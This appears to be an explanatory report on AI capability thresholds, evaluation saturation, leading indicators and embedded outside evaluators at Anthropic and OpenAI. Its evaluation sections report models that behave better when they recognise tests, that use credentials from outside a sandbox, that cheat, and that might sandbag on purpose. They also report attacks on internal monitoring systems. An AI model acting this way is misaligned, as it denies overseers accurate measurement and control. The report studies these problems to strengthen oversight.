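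The capability also builds up across many organisations. One company might let AI schedule its repairs, another might let it trade electricity and a third might let it order spare parts, each for good reasons. No single developer would see how much of the grid AI was running. Developers reasonably concentrate on AI research and biology, where they can run tests, but this leaves nobody responsible for noticing the buildup.

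### What a threshold would have to measure

No company's policy contains a threshold for this capability, so the following one is a proposal, and its levels are invented.

| Quantity | How to measure it | Possible level |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | How long an AI system has run the project without people taking over | 1 year |
| Budget | How much money it can commit | $100 million |
| Decisions made without people | Audit a sample of the decisions that are expensive or hard to undo | 90% |
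| Difficulty of taking the project back | Switch the AI off in a drill, and time how long people need to restore normal service | Longer than users can manage without it |

A project would cross the threshold only if it passed all four levels. If it passed the first three but people could easily take back control, it would be a highly automated business and not much of a threat. But if hospitals have three days of generator fuel and the grid's staff would need ten days to get it running without AI, people can't safely switch the AI off, even if they have the legal right to. This dependence could develop without any change in the model, because experienced operators retire and companies have little reason to train new ones. Regular drills would reveal the problem and keep the remaining staff in practice.

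An audit of the decisions that people make should leave out trivial ones, because an AI system may make thousands of trivial choices for each important one. A manager who approves every recommendation within ten seconds also isn't really deciding anything. To check for this, an auditor could plant some bad recommendations and count how many the managers reject. The result would also provide an estimate of *c*, the share of errors that people catch, which affects the reliability of the whole project.

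Developers could test parts of this in advance, for example by having a model run a simulated grid for a year in which equipment fails and contractors lie. But only the companies that operate grids and factories can measure how hard it would be for people to take back control, so their regulators would have to apply that part of the threshold. The regulators could start with an early-warning level, reached, for example, when people in a drill take half as long to regain control as users could manage without the service.

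## Can evaluators tell in time that a threshold has been crossed?

An early-warning level helps only if evaluators notice in time that a model has reached it. In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and development (R&D). Most of the company's tests of autonomous work were no longer useful because the model already scored close to the maximum on them. The company based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

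### Tests that are too easy

A test is saturated when models score so high on it that their scores no longer distinguish them. A near-perfect score can't rule out the ability to do tasks harder than any in the test.

Anthropic therefore asked its staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, that the answers were very weak evidence. Anthropic wanted to show that the risk was very low, but the lowest answer was "unlikely", which covered any chance under 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was one in a thousand.

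Five of the 16 people first gave a higher answer. Anthropic messaged them and concluded that they had either meant a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. But following up only with the people who gave worrying answers corrects overestimates of the model and not underestimates. One of the five never answered the question directly, as METR noted in the original version of its review, but Anthropic still reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold.

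The survey's wording may have pushed respondents in the same direction. Its title included the safety level at stake, and Anthropic introduced the key question as one about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument that the risk was very low because the model couldn't fully automate research. Progress could still become dangerously fast if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction.

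METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but mostly for reasons that were not in Anthropic's report. METR relied on its own test results and on the fact that people had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. The second reason is good, but nobody could have given it before the model was released.

For future surveys, METR recommended more participants, neutral wording and the option to give any percentage. OpenAI has since asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. The headcount answer would put OpenAI a little short of the first threshold that Clymer and colleagues proposed, where losing the agents would hurt more than losing half of the technical staff. These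 answers are still guesses, because nobody had to make the trade.

Anthropic still had this problem in August. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests had saturated, and it kept its "low" rating for automated research with noticeably less confidence.

The obvious remedy is harder tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's new set in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that call for judgement. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

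Models still have plenty of room to improve on these tasks, but the tasks cost more to run because a person has to read and judge each proposed test.

Saturation can also make models look more dangerous than they are, if a high score on tidy tasks doesn't carry over to real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites OpenAI's figures on its own agents. From June to October, the length of task they complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. This evidence is useful because it comes from real research, but people probably assign messier tasks as the agents improve, which would hold down the success rate even while ability rose.

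### Wording that nobody can measure

OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement includes producing new generations of models five times as fast as in 2024 for several months, but OpenAI doesn't define a generation or say how many months. Critics also object that a fivefold speed-up may be within the margin of error of existing measurements.

One of the best-studied trends is how fast researchers reduce the computing power needed for a given level of performance. Epoch AI estimates that this requirement halves every 4.5 to 14.3 months, so the fastest plausible rate is about three times the slowest. An evaluator measures a speed-up by dividing one such rate by another. If both rates were this uncertain and their errors were independent, a measured speed-up of 5 would be compatible with anything from about 2.2 to 11. The evaluator could be confident that progress had sped up, but couldn't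 tell whether the company had passed OpenAI's level or was only about halfway to it. The objection is therefore right about the exact level, but wrong if it means that a fivefold speed-up could go unnoticed.

Some critics would rather set the threshold at a time horizon of two months. This is much clearer, but it won't help evaluators until somebody can build a test for it. Two months is more than 300 working hours, and METR's old set of tasks could reliably measure only up to 16 hours.

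*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined how much the companies' policies specify. It scored twelve policies in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best existing policy on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores.

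All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. Several measured risk relative to competitors, which could allow standards to fall across the whole industry.

These scores describe old documents, and Anthropic rewrote its policy two months later. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* observes that the policy's definitions had become more detailed by August 2026. Stelling and colleagues scored only whether a commitment was present, regardless of its quality, so a company could have gained points by adding arbitrary numbers. They accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

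Vague wording matters more now that laws refer to these policies. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A company is less likely to break a promise to respond "as appropriate" than a promise to stop at a particular score, so the law may give companies a reason to keep their wording vague.

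### Models that score below their ability

The most common reason for a misleadingly low score is weak elicitation, such as giving the model poor tools or too little time. A simple check is to double the model's budget. If the score rises, the first result was too low.

Developers can also deliberately limit some abilities. According to Help Net Security, while training Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic limited their gains in skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models. The company says they are about as capable as Opus 5.5 in those areas. This makes the models safer to sell, but evaluators who test only the released versions learn little about what Anthropic could do with a version it kept for itself. It was therefore useful for METR to test an early version that was stronger at AI research.

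Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can also mislead evaluators, because a model may behave better when it thinks someone is checking. Suppose a model would take a forbidden shortcut in 10% of real situations but never takes one when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, evaluators will see the shortcut in only 2% of tests.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic acknowledges makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use. Anthropic also ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated test environment). In most of them, a model could succeed only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The drop is encouraging, but the model's tendency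 to suspect tests makes it harder to interpret.

Some of that fall could come from Mythos 5.2 realising that it was in a test. But Opus 5.5 did almost as well, at 3.3%, and voiced suspicion less often, so better training probably explains most of the improvement. (This assumes that models usually mention their suspicions. A model could have them and write nothing.)

Evaluators can make tests look more like real work, but they also need evidence from outside the tests. Anthropic reviews records of how its staff use the models, monitors training, and uses interpretability research, which tries to work out from the numbers inside a model what it is representing. Monitoring real use is the most direct of these methods, since a model that behaves well only in tests would eventually misbehave in real use. It works only if the monitors are good, and outsiders have found flaws in them. METR reports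 that in October 2026 one of its staff and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. METR had also found several at Anthropic in March.

A model that can tell it is being tested could also deliberately underperform if it had a reason to, perhaps because a high score would lead its developer to restrict it. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an early attempt to check for this. METR had an AI system review the reasoning that GPT-5 wrote out while working, which helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be holding back strategically. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions designed to show whether anything had made the results misleading.

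The same review found that GPT-5 cheated many times, which can inflate a score. Reading a model's reasoning can therefore help evaluators spot scores that are too high or too low, as long as the model writes down what it is really doing. Evaluators can't rely on that indefinitely, and METR expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

### Warnings that arrive late

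A leading indicator, such as applications for permits to build houses, changes before the event that people care about. A lagging indicator, such as the number of occupied houses, changes afterwards. OpenAI's fivefold speed-up is a lagging indicator because it has to last "several months" to count. If that means six, the company will have made two and a half years' progress at the 2024 pace before it can confirm that it has reached the level. Clymer and colleagues estimated that most of the safety practices they recommend take more than two years to prepare.

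In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 measures that could reveal automation earlier or show how it was affecting people's ability to oversee research.

| Measure | What it could reveal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | Whether models could take over more of the work | Most tests cover software engineering, and they saturate |
| Trials of people, AI systems and mixed teams | Whether people still add anything | Skilled participants are expensive |
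| Staged sabotage by an AI system | Whether the company's oversight would catch it | Needs a realistic copy of the company's systems |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | How closely people need to watch the models | Models may recognise the tests |
| Computing power needed for a fixed score | How fast algorithms are improving | May require new training runs |
| Staff surveys on use and productivity | Where AI helps, and whether safety teams gain as much as others | People misjudge their own gains |
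| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Whether people are handing over control | Someone has to define which decisions count |
| How researchers spend their time | Whether they still check AI's work | Privacy |
| Defects in AI-produced work | How much reviewers miss | Someone has to label and track the work |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Whether oversight has to become stricter | The company has to detect them |
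| Number and performance of researchers | Whether AI is replacing people who could oversee it | Headcount also changes for other reasons |
| How the company divides its computing power | Whether more goes to AI working internally | Someone has to classify the uses |
| Computing's share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing labour | The price of chips also affects it |
| Actions that AI may take without approval | How much the company trusts AI to act alone | Teams have to keep the list up to date |

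Scores on research tasks should change earliest, because a model can have an ability before a company reorganises its work to use it. Headcount should change late, because few companies would lay off researchers before they were confident that AI could replace them. But early signs produce more false alarms. A model could do well on research tasks and still make little difference if its users had too few chips.

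Chan and colleagues therefore recommend using the measures together. If a company let AI make more of its important decisions while a growing share of AI's work had defects, that would be much more worrying than either change alone. They suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures confidentially and perhaps publish only totals for the whole industry.

Companies have begun to publish some of these figures. OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026, up 62% from September, and that the 90th percentile was $23,000 a day. The median would come to about $600,000 over a working year, comparable to a high salary, although OpenAI used the prices customers pay and its own costs are presumably lower. OpenAI also reported that its recorded effort on safety and alignment grew by 77% from January to September. This growth is reassuring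 about the company's priorities, but more hours of work don't guarantee that safety research is keeping up.

OpenAI wants the law to require all leading companies to publish indicators of this kind. Without such a law, each company can choose the figures that suit it and stop publishing them when they become embarrassing.

OpenAI has also proposed tracking the perplexity of its base models, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*. A base model has finished its main training but not the later training that turns it into an assistant. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word in a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words. Developers can measure perplexity before a model becomes a product, so it could give an earlier warning than benchmark scores. It also has no obvious limit that models are about to reach.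 But it doesn't capture what a model gains from later training, which has recently been a great deal, and nobody knows what level of perplexity would correspond to a dangerous ability.

### Who makes the decision

All of these measurements require judgement, so it matters who makes it. At present the developer does, and it has all the information but also the most to lose if its model is found to be dangerous. Many companies also lack an internal check. Seven of the twelve policies that Stelling and colleagues examined scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive responsible for risk was also zero.

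An invited reviewer adds an outside opinion, but sees what the company chooses to show. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its own report. METR had to take many of the company's answers on trust, and warned that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to mislead it. When METR reviewed the February 2026 report, Anthropic had the right to block publication of the review. Anthropic didn't block it or remove anything, but a reviewer who needs permission to publish may write more cautiously.

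In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with roughly the same access as an employee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. The two companies have since kept these promises to very different degrees.

Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools in October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), staff may talk to the researchers as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customers' data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic can't block what METR publishes. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that the company can ask for redactions only in narrow categories, and that METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

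As written, these terms are much better than the ones METR accepted for its November assessment of Anthropic's acceleration, when the company could redact anything that wasn't already public. In the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish described that assessment as separate from the new programme. Whether the terms hold in practice will become clearer when METR wants to publish figures that Anthropic considers commercially sensitive.

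Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams of examiners, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Six people could still thoroughly examine one well-chosen question, such as whether a model has crossed a threshold, if they were free to choose it.

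Anthropic's other embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, is less independent than METR. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. The two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can afford to lose a client, though losing its access would be harder.

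OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16, as Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, recounts:

- Apollo Research will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.
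- Transluce will spend about six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal messages, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policy. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired agree that it has retreated from the pledge. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling a different promise, the accord on outside auditing that several companies signed at the White House in September.

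The limits on publication are also tighter at OpenAI than at Anthropic. Apollo can't report what it learned from an employee unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, although it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those may be the most important models for an AI research threshold, because a company can use them to speed up its own work long before it sells them.

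| Who judges | Access | Independence | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Everything | None | Decides for itself |
| Invited reviewer, such as METR in May 2026 | Extra documents and written answers | Depends on the next invitation | Anthropic could veto the review |
| METR inside Anthropic | Close to an employee's | Takes no payment, but depends on access | No veto, and redactions in narrow categories |
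| Evaluators inside OpenAI | Whatever each project's agreement covers | Varies by organisation | Varies, with limits on internal models and interviews |
| A government body | What companies offer or the law requires | No need to please the company | Depends on its legal powers |

Companies can fairly object that deeper access creates a security risk, because an evaluator that holds a company's secrets becomes a target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but the damage could have been greater if it had been storing details of unreleased models.

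Even the best-informed evaluator can't currently make a threshold take effect. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that in November, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed its AI research threshold. But the duties in the policy depend on the company's own determination. An evaluator who disagrees can publish, within the agreed limits, and hope that the public or a regulator responds.

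A government could do more, because it can require access and order a company to stop. The UK AI Security Institute tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release, but no government body appears to rule on whether a company has crossed one of its own thresholds. Amodei wants American legislation to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. A regulator would need staff who understand the evidence as well as METR's do, thresholds clear enough to enforce, and protection from political pressure, because a government that wants its own companies to stay ahead of foreign ones may be as reluctant as those companies to find that a model has crossed a threshold.
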